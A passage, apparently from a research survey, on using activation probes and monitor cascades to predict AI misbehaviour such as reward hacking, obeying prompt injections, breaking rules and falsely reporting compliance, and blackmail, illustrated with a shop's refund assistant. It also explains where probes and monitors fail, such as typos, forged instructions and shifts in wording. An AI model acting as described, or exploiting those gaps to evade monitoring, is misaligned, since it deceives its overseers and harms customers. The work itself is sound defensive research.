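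Researchers can also watch a tendency develop during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives successive versions of a model the same set of candidate solutions. Some of these are hacks, which score at least 0.8 on the test used for training but below 0.1 on a test of what the developers want. The researchers use a probe to read the activations just before the model assesses a solution. Because the solutions never change, the probe can't simply be detecting an exploit that the latest version has written. The method can show that a model is changing in ways that might lead to cheating, but it doesn't predict whether the model will cheat on a particular task.

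### Forecasts that change during reasoning

When random sampling can lead the same prompt to either good or bad behaviour, the matched cases have to be different continuations of that prompt. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) studied such continuations in four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. It covered six behaviours, including obeying prompt injections, complying with requests that a model should perhaps refuse, and siding with a user who was in the wrong.

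They sampled ten responses to each prompt. Depending on the model and behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts led to both outcomes. To find out when the outcome became likely, they cut each response after every sentence and let the model finish it ten times. The label for the *k*-th sentence is the share of those ten continuations in which the behaviour occurs:

*p*ₖ = (1/10) Σ *B*ⱼ

where *B*ⱼ is 1 if it occurs in continuation *j* and 0 if it doesn't. A response of 50 sentences needs 500 continuations, so this is a way of making training data and not something a shop could do for every customer.

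Small differences in wording could greatly affect the chance that a response ended in compliance. In one example, the chance was 70% when the response began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to".

Linear probes on the activations at the end of each sentence identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, with accuracy above 70% in 20 of 24 combinations of model and behaviour. These averages include sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour is already under way. The researchers compared the probes only with random guesses and the average of the data, not with a classifier that reads the same partial reasoning. Such a classifier could also predict a refusal if the model had just written that it should refuse.

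A second experiment gives better evidence that the probes distinguish between continuations. At each step, the software generated several possible next sentences and kept the one with the highest or lowest probe score. Without this selection, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B sided 70% of the time with users who were in the wrong. Choosing low scores reduced this to 14%, and choosing high scores raised it to 94%. The candidates all continued the same prompt, so a score that reflected only the situation couldn't have separated them. But they differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't show that the activations contained more information than the text.

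Probes that the researchers trained on final answers alone could recognise the behaviour once it had occurred but were much worse at predicting it, especially early in the reasoning. A probe trained on completed improper refunds would therefore predict the next one poorly. The shop should also test any probe on new kinds of refund request, because Kortukov and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same behaviour.

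### The shape of the score over time

A monitor that scores every token can also use how the score changes across tokens. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) call this sequence of scores a probe trajectory and use it to predict harmful responses and wrong answers to mathematical problems in seven reasoning models.

Single-token scores were too unstable to use directly. They changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore kept a running maximum. If **z**ᵢ is the vector that the probe computes at token *i*, the score at token *t* depends on

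**z̄**ₜ = max **z**ᵢ for *i* ≤ *t*

with the maximum taken separately for each entry. A second classifier uses features of the resulting curve, such as its average, slope, variability and final value.

Trajectory features added an average of 21.7 AUC points in the 34 combinations of model, training data and test data where the ordinary pooled score had an AUC below 0.70. The researchers tested 112 combinations, but the average reported in the abstract covers only those 34. Where the ordinary score already worked, there was little room for improvement. For Qwen3-4B on WildGuardTest, for example, the AUC rose only from 0.960 to 0.965.

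Some of the weak scores ranked responses in the wrong order. On the Aegis dataset, the ordinary score for Gemma-4-12B had an AUC of 0.307, so harmful responses usually scored lower than safe ones. Reversing the score would give 0.693. A trajectory classifier trained on labelled Aegis examples reached 0.933, but part of that improvement could have come from learning to reverse the score. A classifier trained on a different dataset, where the score ranked responses in the right order, still reached 0.802 on Aegis, which is better evidence that the shape of the curve contains useful information.

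These tests also mix harmful requests with harmless ones, and a harmless request rarely leads to a harmful response. For Qwen3-14B, a probe trained to recognise harmful content in existing texts had an AUC of 0.959, and one trained on the model's own behaviour had an AUC of 0.972. The researchers welcome the similar scores because existing texts take less work to use than labelled behaviour. But the similarity also suggests that recognising a dangerous situation accounts for most of the performance.

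The most relevant cases are those where the written reasoning and the response disagree, for example when the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful. At a 5% false positive rate, the ordinary score and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of these cases, with no significant difference between them. The activations therefore seem to contain some signs of harm that are missing from the written reasoning.

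Forecasts of harmful responses kept improving as the model reasoned, so the most reliable forecasts came late. Forecasts of mathematical errors were almost at their best after the first 5% of the reasoning, but they transferred less well. A trajectory classifier trained on the MATH problems lost 18.7 AUC points when applied to GSM8K.

### Seeing an attack and obeying it

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, separates detecting a prompt injection from predicting whether a model will obey it. The tests use AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, calendars and files. Of 280 cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 40 contained no attack, 99 contained an attack that the model ignored, and 141 contained an attack that led it to call an unsafe tool.

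Sinha first trained a probe to distinguish the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. It flagged all 141 before the tool call, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the model ignored the attack and 18 of the 40 without an attack, so in effect it was detecting attacks. Sinha then trained probes only on cases with an attack, so that the presence of an attack could no longer explain the labels. The table gives AUCs for three models, using only information from before the tool call.

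| Model | First probe, detecting an attack | First probe, predicting compliance | Probe trained only on attacks, predicting compliance | Word-frequency classifier, predicting compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.945 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.921 |

Retraining the same type of classifier on the new data raised Qwen's AUC from 0.672 to 0.763, and switching to logistic regression added the rest of the improvement. The Mistral results also show that the same training comparison can produce quite different probes. Mistral's first probe predicted compliance fairly well but gave ignored attacks lower scores than messages without an attack.

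The activations therefore contain information about compliance before the unsafe call, but so does the text, since word frequencies predicted compliance about as well as the activations did, or better. When Sinha tested the classifiers on tasks they hadn't seen in training, the probe beat word frequencies slightly for Qwen (0.795 to 0.780) and by more for Mistral (0.856 to 0.806), and the two tied for OLMo at 0.905.

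The probes transferred less consistently to other attacks and settings. Qwen's logistic probe fell to 0.572 on four other kinds of attack and to 0.684 on travel tasks. A simpler probe based on average activations reached 0.756 on the attacks and 0.837 on the travel tasks, but the travel test included only 15 unsafe cases.

When Sinha asked Qwen to estimate the chance that it would comply, its estimates predicted compliance poorly (AUC 0.615), although it could tell almost perfectly whether an attack was present.

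Sinha suggests that a poor choice of training comparison could explain some of the failures that Fomin and colleagues reported, but didn't rerun their experiments. The explanation fits the Qwen direction, which came from comparing two models, but is less convincing for the Llama probes that Fomin and colleagues built to predict future behaviour.

*SEAM* (2026) provides further evidence that agents can recognise harm without avoiding it. The study tests computer-operating agents on tasks where information from different pages reveals that an action is dangerous, such as booking an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. When asked, agents that reasoned first said to stop on 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and on 9% to 15% of harmless counterparts. Yet one DeepSeek model, at its default setting, wrote down the conflict and went ahead anyway in more than 80% of its harmful runs. A readout of recognised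 danger would be active in those runs, but also in many runs where the agent stops.

### Tasks that differ in one fact

The experiment by Fayyazi and colleagues comes closest to the definition of intent given above. They wrote 24 types of task for AI agents, such as exporting data or granting someone access to a system. Each task has two versions, and an important action is allowed in only one of them. The versions differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy or a message from the owner. After reading the fact, the four open models they tested broke the rule in 2% to 13% of runs.

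The researchers compared the readout with a text classifier and with a language model that monitors the agent's reasoning. The table gives AUCs within each model and type of task. The monitor's figures come from about a third of the cases.

| Moment and comparison | Readout | Text classifier | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Just before the action, against the agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
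| Just before the action, against the same action when allowed | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Just before the action, against both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

Before the agent reads the deciding fact, every method necessarily performs at chance. Just afterwards, the readout is slightly better than the text methods, but its AUC of 0.580 is too low to be much use as an alarm. While the agent develops its plan, the text classifier outperforms the readout. By the time the readout becomes accurate, the agent has usually written its plan down, and the text methods do about as well.

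The comparisons just before the action show that the readout needs to represent both the type of action and whether someone has allowed it. The same action is harmless when it is allowed, and the agent takes many harmless actions even in a run where permission for the harmful one is missing. The readout also reached an AUC of 0.81 on categories of task absent from its training data. Fayyazi and colleagues' readout therefore meets the requirements that Fomin and colleagues propose better than the others do, though mostly at a point where reading the text would work too.

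The readout had a clearer advantage over the monitor when agents tried to hide their reasons. Some agents broke a rule and then falsely reported that they hadn't. When the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the readout predicted these false reports with an AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.652 for the monitor. A text classifier trained on examples reached 0.777, but its difference from the readout wasn't statistically significant.

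Intent can also persist after an intervention. When the readout predicted a violation, the researchers steered the model and had it write that turn again. In Gemma-4, this cut violations at that step from 41% to 5.5% of cases. But 70% of the violations prevented at that step still occurred within the next six turns, because the rest of the conversation still favoured the forbidden action. The shop would need to check every proposed refund, not just the first suspicious one.

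The researchers conclude that their readout detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. On AgentDojo, attackers signed their instructions with the user's name, the agents treated them as genuine, and the readout did not flag the resulting actions. After the researchers recalibrated it on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it could distinguish runs in which an agent followed a forged instruction from runs in which the agent saw one but didn't follow it, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98. Similarly, if a shop trained its probe only on refunds the assistant knew were improper, the probe could miss a refund the assistant issued because of a forged note from the manager.

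## Why an accurate readout can fail to predict behaviour

A readout can correctly identify what a model represents and still fail to predict what the model will do. One example is the refund that the assistant issues because of a forged note. Better training data or a better test can fix some causes of this failure, but others limit every readout.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model's activations contain information about a possible outcome, that the model is computing that outcome, and that the information influences what the model does. Suppose a shop gives refunds only within 30 days, and its AI assistant refuses a late request. A probe might find the purchase date in the activations even if the model never compared it with the deadline. Or the model might have made the comparison but refused because the receipt was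 missing.

### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can learn a distinction that the model doesn't make. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this in ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A probe can learn random tags only by memorising each word's tag.

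A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with an extra layer, which can learn more complex patterns, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's high score on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe can score almost as high by memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. The word "love" always has the same random tag, though in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity helps in choosing between probes, but it doesn't show that the model uses what a probe finds.

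In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes on these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was about the same for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from pretrained word vectors, because accuracy was only 60% to 63% when networks started with random vectors instead. A large language model has learned from far more varied text, so it probably carries even more information that is irrelevant to any one decision.

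Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it and seeing what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier for a property, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

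| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

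Across the six properties in the study, how accurately a probe could read a property from BERT had almost no relation to how much removing that property mattered (a rank correlation of 0.09). Parts of speech and phrase boundaries were both easy to read. BERT evidently uses parts of speech, but removing the information about phrase boundaries did not harm its performance.

In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did. A property may therefore be unused in one task and slightly useful in another. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in a layer before the one the researchers changed.

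Even if this objection holds, a probe may still predict behaviour that it can't explain. Suppose customers who have waited longest write the angriest emails, and the assistant refuses late refunds regardless of how angry the customer is. An anger probe would then predict refusals, although removing the anger direction wouldn't change them. The shop could use the probe to estimate how many refusals to expect, but not to conclude that anger causes them. The forecast would also fail if late customers stopped being angry. For example, if the shop sent a voucher to everyone who had waited a month, those customers might calm down, and the probe would miss their refusals.

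### Correlates of the label

The anger probe relies on a real correlation among the shop's customers. Other correlations exist only because of how researchers put a dataset together. For example, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that a probe for malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets as its training prompts, but 0.912 on prompts from a dataset not used in training.

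In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes, each on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the label. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79% of the rewritten prompts from one collection. It flagged only 4% when GPT-4o also rephrased them, so it had learned the style of the requests more than their danger. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B made the opposite error at an even higher rate. It was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but flagged fewer than 1% of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

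Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers that only count words and short phrases, and these scored 84% to 100% on familiar data. Such classifiers show how much of a probe's performance the wording could explain. For a fair comparison, the probe and the text classifier need the same training and test examples and the same cutoff in the text, as in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026). Even if the probe scores higher, the information may still be in the text, because the model computes its activations from the text and a weak classifier may fail to extract that information. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* therefore treats a higher probe score only as an advantage over the particular classifiers tested.

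Some probes do outperform classifiers that use only the text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses probes to sort prompts into six levels of mental difficulty. The probes were 90% accurate, compared with 73% for a word-frequency classifier and 62% for sentence embeddings. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses probes to detect unsafe items that a safety classifier has missed. Depending on the classifier and dataset, the probes detected 29% to 81% of these items, while a text classifier detected 7% to 56% and was at least 21.6 percentage points behind in every case. The safety classifier's mistakes may be harder to predict from wording alone.

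If researchers suspect that a probe relies on a specific correlate, they can also shuffle the labels among cases that share it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict when copying an activation vector from a model's reasoning into another run will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled within each position, which keeps the success rate at that position the same but removes any link between a label and its vector. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for another, so they must have used something besides position.

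### Lie detectors tested on matched pairs

Researchers can use matched pairs to remove a correlate instead of estimating its effect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this to test probes meant to recognise false answers. They had three models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as someone who rejects the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. The true answers followed one system prompt (the instructions that set a model's role) and the false ones another, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the role. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same role-play prompt.

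A separate test puts correctness in conflict with following instructions. The model receives a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" follows the instruction but is wrong. The table gives AUCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than correct ones.

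| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and false answers after identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

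The first two probes appear accurate only when the two answers follow different prompts. The next two remain accurate with matched prompts but do badly when the obedient answer is false. The researchers designed the last probe and trained it on cases where the obedient answer is false, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with matched prompts is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-play.

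The two-text probe that worked well on Anthropic's sleeper agents scored only 0.549 here, even with different prompts. Anthropic built it to detect hidden misbehaviour rather than role-play, but the result shows that a high AUC on one kind of dishonesty guarantees little about performance on another.

Controls can exclude only the correlates that someone has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, yet its AUC with matched prompts was 0.171. The probe must have picked up some other correlate, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know which.

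### Typing errors and new sources

Small changes to a text can make a probe less accurate if they fall where the probe reads. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's turn in Llama-3.1-8B. With the false positive rate held at 1%, the probe caught 97.4% of them. After they added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, mostly near the end, it caught 85.4%. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so someone who checked only the AUC would have missed most of the decline.

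A typo changes the direction of the activation vector at its own token by 43° to 56°, but the change shrinks to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The researchers therefore read the activations from a short fixed text added after the message, in a separate branch of the computation that doesn't affect the reply. This reduced the loss from 12.0 percentage points to 0.6.

Switching to a new data source reduced probe performance more than typos did. When David and colleagues tested five probe designs on a dataset left out of training, AUC was between 0.81 and 0.92 before they added any typos. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes that classify medical statements as true or false. Changes in writing style or medical specialty reduced performance only slightly, but switching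 to a different collection of questions lowered AUC by 0.12 in one case and 0.21 in another.

When the dataset changes, a model's activations usually still contain the information a probe was trained to read. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Linear probes still worked when trained and tested on the same dataset, so each dataset's activations contained the information. But the activations represented it differently across datasets, especially for long answers.

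The simplest way to check for correlates that nobody has identified is to leave a whole source out of the probe's training data and test the probe on it. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) applies this test to probes that rate the proficiency level of language learners' essays. Exams set particular topics at particular levels, so a probe can use the topic as a clue to the level. Testing on an unseen collection exposes this shortcut but doesn't remove it from the probe.

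### Reading an option the model rejects

Sion's experiment ran into several of these problems in turn. Gemma 4 31B was given a description of a small network of paths and answered with one letter, A or B, to choose an action. Sion tried to identify the state two steps along the path the model was about to reject, using the activations just before the answer. Those activations might contain that state if the model evaluates both options before choosing.

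Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and opened the test data only once. The test used 293 pairs of descriptions that differed in the rejected path, and the probe had to pick the right state out of six for both descriptions in a pair. It succeeded on 2.0% of the pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5%. The hypothesis failed Sion's criterion.

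The information may still have been present. Later checks showed that the probe couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt plainly named, because it represented the candidate labels without their context. When Sion replaced these representations with activations from the places where the model had read the labels, success on development data rose to 69%.

But this version allowed a shortcut. Only two states were two steps from the start, one on each path, so a probe that could identify the one on the chosen path could identify the other by elimination. A control that used this elimination succeeded on 82% of pairs. The shop would have the same problem with an assistant that either grants or refuses a refund, because a probe that seems to detect the rejected option may be detecting only the chosen one.

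Sion then built matched descriptions in which two states on the rejected path swap roles while the choice and the candidates' activations stay the same. This time the probe passed checks on its sensitivity. It identified a state on the chosen path from 12 candidates 89% of the time. On the rejected path, it picked the right one of the two states 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Accuracy was 70% when the differing lines came earlier in the description, so that the candidates' activations could differ too.

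These follow-up results are exploratory and come from one model and one type of probe. They suggest that the chosen path is easier to read from Gemma's activations than the rejected one, but Sion doesn't treat this as established. Sion also didn't test whether the model computes possible futures step by step or whether information about those futures influences its choice.

### The ceiling set by random sampling

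Even a perfect readout of the prompt can't predict which response the model will randomly sample. Suppose the assistant refuses 80% of the time on half of the shop's prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. A perfect readout would score each prompt in the first half 0.8 and each in the second 0.2.

To find the AUC, draw one refusal and one acceptance at random. The refusal comes from the first half with probability 0.8, and the acceptance comes from the second half with probability 0.8. The refusal therefore has the higher score with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both come from the same half, and tie, with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Counting ties as half,

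AUC = 0.64 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.80

No other readout of the prompt can do better, because every run of a prompt starts from the same activations and the best possible ranking puts prompts in order of their refusal rates. More generally, if *m* is the average rate and *D* is the average difference between the rates of two randomly drawn prompts, the highest possible AUC is

AUC_max = ½ + *D* / (4*m*(1 − *m*))

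In the example, two random prompts come from different halves half the time and then differ by 0.6, so *D* is 0.3. With *m* = 0.5, the formula again gives 0.80. For repeated runs of a single prompt, such as the one that led to blackmail 22% of the time, *D* is 0 and the ceiling is 0.5.

An AUC of 0.78 may therefore be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how much the model's behaviour varies from run to run. Researchers can find out which by sampling many replies to each prompt and estimating how often the behaviour occurs. With too few replies, they can overestimate the best possible AUC. If the true rate were 50% for every prompt, for example, the best possible AUC would be 0.5, but estimates from ten replies per prompt would differ by chance and put it at about 0.68.

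Labels also improve when each one records what most of several replies did. In the example, the ceiling rises to 0.94 with five replies and 0.98 with nine. But these labels describe the model's tendency on a prompt, so a shop that wants to predict whether the next reply will be a refusal still faces a ceiling of 0.80. Single-reply labels can still train a good probe if there are enough prompts, because the random errors average out.

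Labels for what a model "believes" also need checking. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant and discarded the questions it got wrong, because otherwise some of the answers labelled as lies would have been mistakes.

The ceiling applies only to readings taken before the random choices. Once the model has written a few words, its activations reflect them, and the odds may have changed a lot. Always choosing the most probable token removes the ceiling, but most chatbots don't do this.

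### What one pass can't work out

Features read before a model generates text may not reveal some outcomes, even if generation involves no randomness. Suppose a warehouse log lists rearrangements of five parcels on five shelves, and the model has to state the final order. If it writes down the new order after every entry, it can handle a log of any length. In a single forward pass, it has to track all the rearrangements in a fixed number of layers. A longer log gives it more tokens to process in parallel, but no more layers to combine the results.

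Computer scientists compare a forward pass to a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the length of its input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) concludes that essentially all known results place models without written reasoning in TC⁰, the class of problems that such circuits can solve at a reasonable size. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that writes *T* intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. Researchers widely believe that the log puzzle lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

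*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a limit on accuracy. Any procedure that runs a model a fixed number of times, with only shallow calculations in between, can be no more accurate than the best shallow circuit. A prefill followed by a linear probe is one such procedure. If the assistant always solves the puzzle by reasoning, a probe that predicted its answer from the prompt would also solve the puzzle. Suppose each log entry randomly rearranges the parcels in a way that amounts to an even number of two-parcel swaps, so 60 final orders are possible. On the standard assumption, no such probe can do better than guessing among the 60 once the log is long enough. If entries can also amount to an odd number of swaps, 120 orders are possible, but a shallow circuit can rule out half of them by working out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even.

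He et al. tested the theory on small models with the version of the puzzle that has 60 possible answers. Models that wrote out each step solved logs of 8 to 128 entries, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. Erasing the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop shows that the open models relied on their written reasoning, but not that a readout of the prompt must fail, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on those problems.

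Reading the activations a few tokens into the reasoning may not help predict behaviour. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) and Li and colleagues both found that reasoning adds little to a model's computational power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites proofs that, for some problems such as multiplication, one idealised type of model needs a number of steps at least proportional to the number of symbols in the input. But few results of this kind exist.

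Once the model has reasoned, a shallow calculation on its activations is enough to find the answer, because the model produces its final answer in one pass over the finished text. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes that predict whether a model will intervene beat a text classifier modestly before the model reasoned and by much more afterwards. However, the classifier saw only the input, so the probes' larger lead may reflect the written reasoning rather than anything hidden in the activations.

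The theory's limits apply as inputs grow without bound, so we can infer little from it about any particular prompt. A model could also solve the log puzzle by combining neighbouring entries in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one result remains. A log of 1,000 entries takes only ten such rounds, which might fit into 80 layers if training had produced the right weights. Researchers know of no comparable shortcut for some other problems, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number.

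One lower bound for models with several layers doesn't rest on any unproven assumption. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), it applies when

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* their size, *p* the number of bits per value, *L* the number of layers and *n* the length of the prompt. In a model with vectors of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each, the left side is about 131,000. Even with a single layer, the prompt would need about 2²⁷² tokens before the bound applied. It proves that written reasoning can help in principle but can't explain why a real model needs it.

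Most of a shop's decisions also don't require long chains of dependent steps. Many answers are settled before the reasoning starts, as "Predicting the answer before it is written" describes. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that probes could predict with over 90% accuracy whether a model would call a tool, before it had written any reasoning. Even for a serial problem, a probe might correctly predict that the assistant will take a long time or will probably make a mistake. The limit matters most when an action depends on the exact result of a long calculation, such as whether a year of purchases, returns and credits leaves the customer in debt.

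### Input that arrives after the reading

An assistant that can use tools may not yet have the fact that determines its action when its activations are read. Suppose a customer tells a shop's assistant that a parcel never arrived, and the assistant checks the courier's system. It will pay the refund if the system shows that the parcel was lost and refuse if it shows that someone signed for it. Until the result arrives, the activations are the same in both cases. If the two results are equally likely for every such request, no reading taken from the customer's message can predict refunds with an AUC above 0.5, even if the assistant follows the rule perfectly.

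*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures how easily later text changes an agent's preferred action. The researchers interrupted the agent during its reasoning, inserted reasoning that favoured its second choice, and made it choose immediately. In cases where the second choice differed from what the agent eventually did, it switched every time if the strength of its original preference was below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.95 or above, it still switched 62.5% of the time. Inserting a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added text mattered.

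An agent may give more or less weight to a tool result, such as a courier's message, than to inserted reasoning that appears to be its own. But the experiment shows that an agent can strongly prefer an action without having settled on it. The shop can test this by keeping the customer's message fixed and varying what the courier's system reports. If the assistant's action changes with the report, the shop needs a new reading after every tool result and before the payment goes out.

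Further training can also change what a direction means, so a readout that passes all these tests on one version of the assistant needs testing again on the next.

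## Using a readout to choose what gets a full check

A readout may make too many mistakes for the shop to block refunds based on its score alone, but it can still pick out conversations that need a closer look. In a cascade, a readout scores every conversation, and a slower, more accurate reviewer, usually another language model, examines only those with suspicious scores. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which quick tests discarded most candidates and slower tests examined the rest.

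### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose the shop's assistant handles a million conversations, and 0.1% of them are attempts at refund fraud. A probe that catches 90% of the attempts, with a false positive rate of 1%, flags 900 of the 1,000 fraud attempts and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest conversations. Only 8% of the flagged conversations are fraud attempts, so if the shop froze every flagged refund, it would freeze the refunds of about 11 honest customers for each fraudster.

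If π is the share of harmful cases, *r* the share of them that the probe catches and *a* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*a*)

When harm is rare, the share of flagged cases that are harmful depends mostly on the false positive rate, *a*. Cutting *a* to 0.1% would raise that share from 8% to 47%, while catching every fraud would raise it only to 9%.

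The same flags work much better as a list of conversations to review, because they cover only 1.1% of the total. If *c*₁ is the cost of scoring a conversation, *c*₂ the cost of reviewing one and *f* the flagged share, the average cost per conversation is

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

At the prices given earlier, it would cost $20,000 to have GPT-6.2 Astra review all million 1,000-token conversations and write a 300-token explanation for each. Reviewing only the flagged ones would cost about $218, and the probe adds almost nothing to that if the assistant is already running. A cascade saves much less with a cheaper reviewer such as GPT-6 Luna, which could review everything for $250. If Luna were accurate enough, the shop would hardly need a cascade.

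The reviewer also has to be accurate on the conversations the probe flags. Suppose it confirms 95% of the flagged frauds and wrongly confirms 2% of the flagged honest conversations. The shop ends up with 855 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so 81% of its alarms are correct. But the honest conversations that a probe wrongly flags probably look more like fraud than most do, and the reviewer may misjudge them too. The shop should therefore measure the reviewer's error rate on flagged conversations rather than ordinary ones.

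No reviewer sees the 100 frauds that the probe missed. The shop could lower the threshold until the probe catches, say, 99% of frauds at a false positive rate of 10%. That would add 90,000 reviews and catch 90 more frauds. The shop would find one fraud for every 1,000 additional reviews, compared with one for every 12 reviews at the original threshold. With Astra as the reviewer, each additional fraud would cost $20 to find, which is worth paying if the typical fraud is a $500 refund but not if it is a $10 refund.

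The shop would also struggle to find out how many frauds it misses. Among the 989,110 unflagged conversations, about one in 9,900 is a fraud, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The shop could plant test cases to measure the probe's catch rate, but only for the kinds of fraud that someone thought to plant.

The results are very different when misconduct is common. Reward hacking occurred in at least half of the agent runs that Goodfire examined. If half of the runs involved hacking, the same probe would flag 45.5% of all runs, and 99% of the flagged runs would involve hacking. A cascade would save only about half the cost of reviewing every run, but the developer could reasonably pause a run on the probe's score alone.

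### What a cheap first stage can match

The 90% and 1% figures are assumptions, and how close real probes come to them depends on the task. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested several ways to detect jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They wanted to reduce the cost of an earlier defence, in which a separate model screens the conversation. Having Claude 3.5 Haiku screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conversations, for example, raised computing costs by about 25%.

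The researchers trained every classifier on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models. Half were attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. To add variety, the researchers put many of the prompts into jailbreak templates, other languages or ciphers. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions in familiar and new disguises, and 2,500 prompts from people who had gotten harmful answers from a Claude model.

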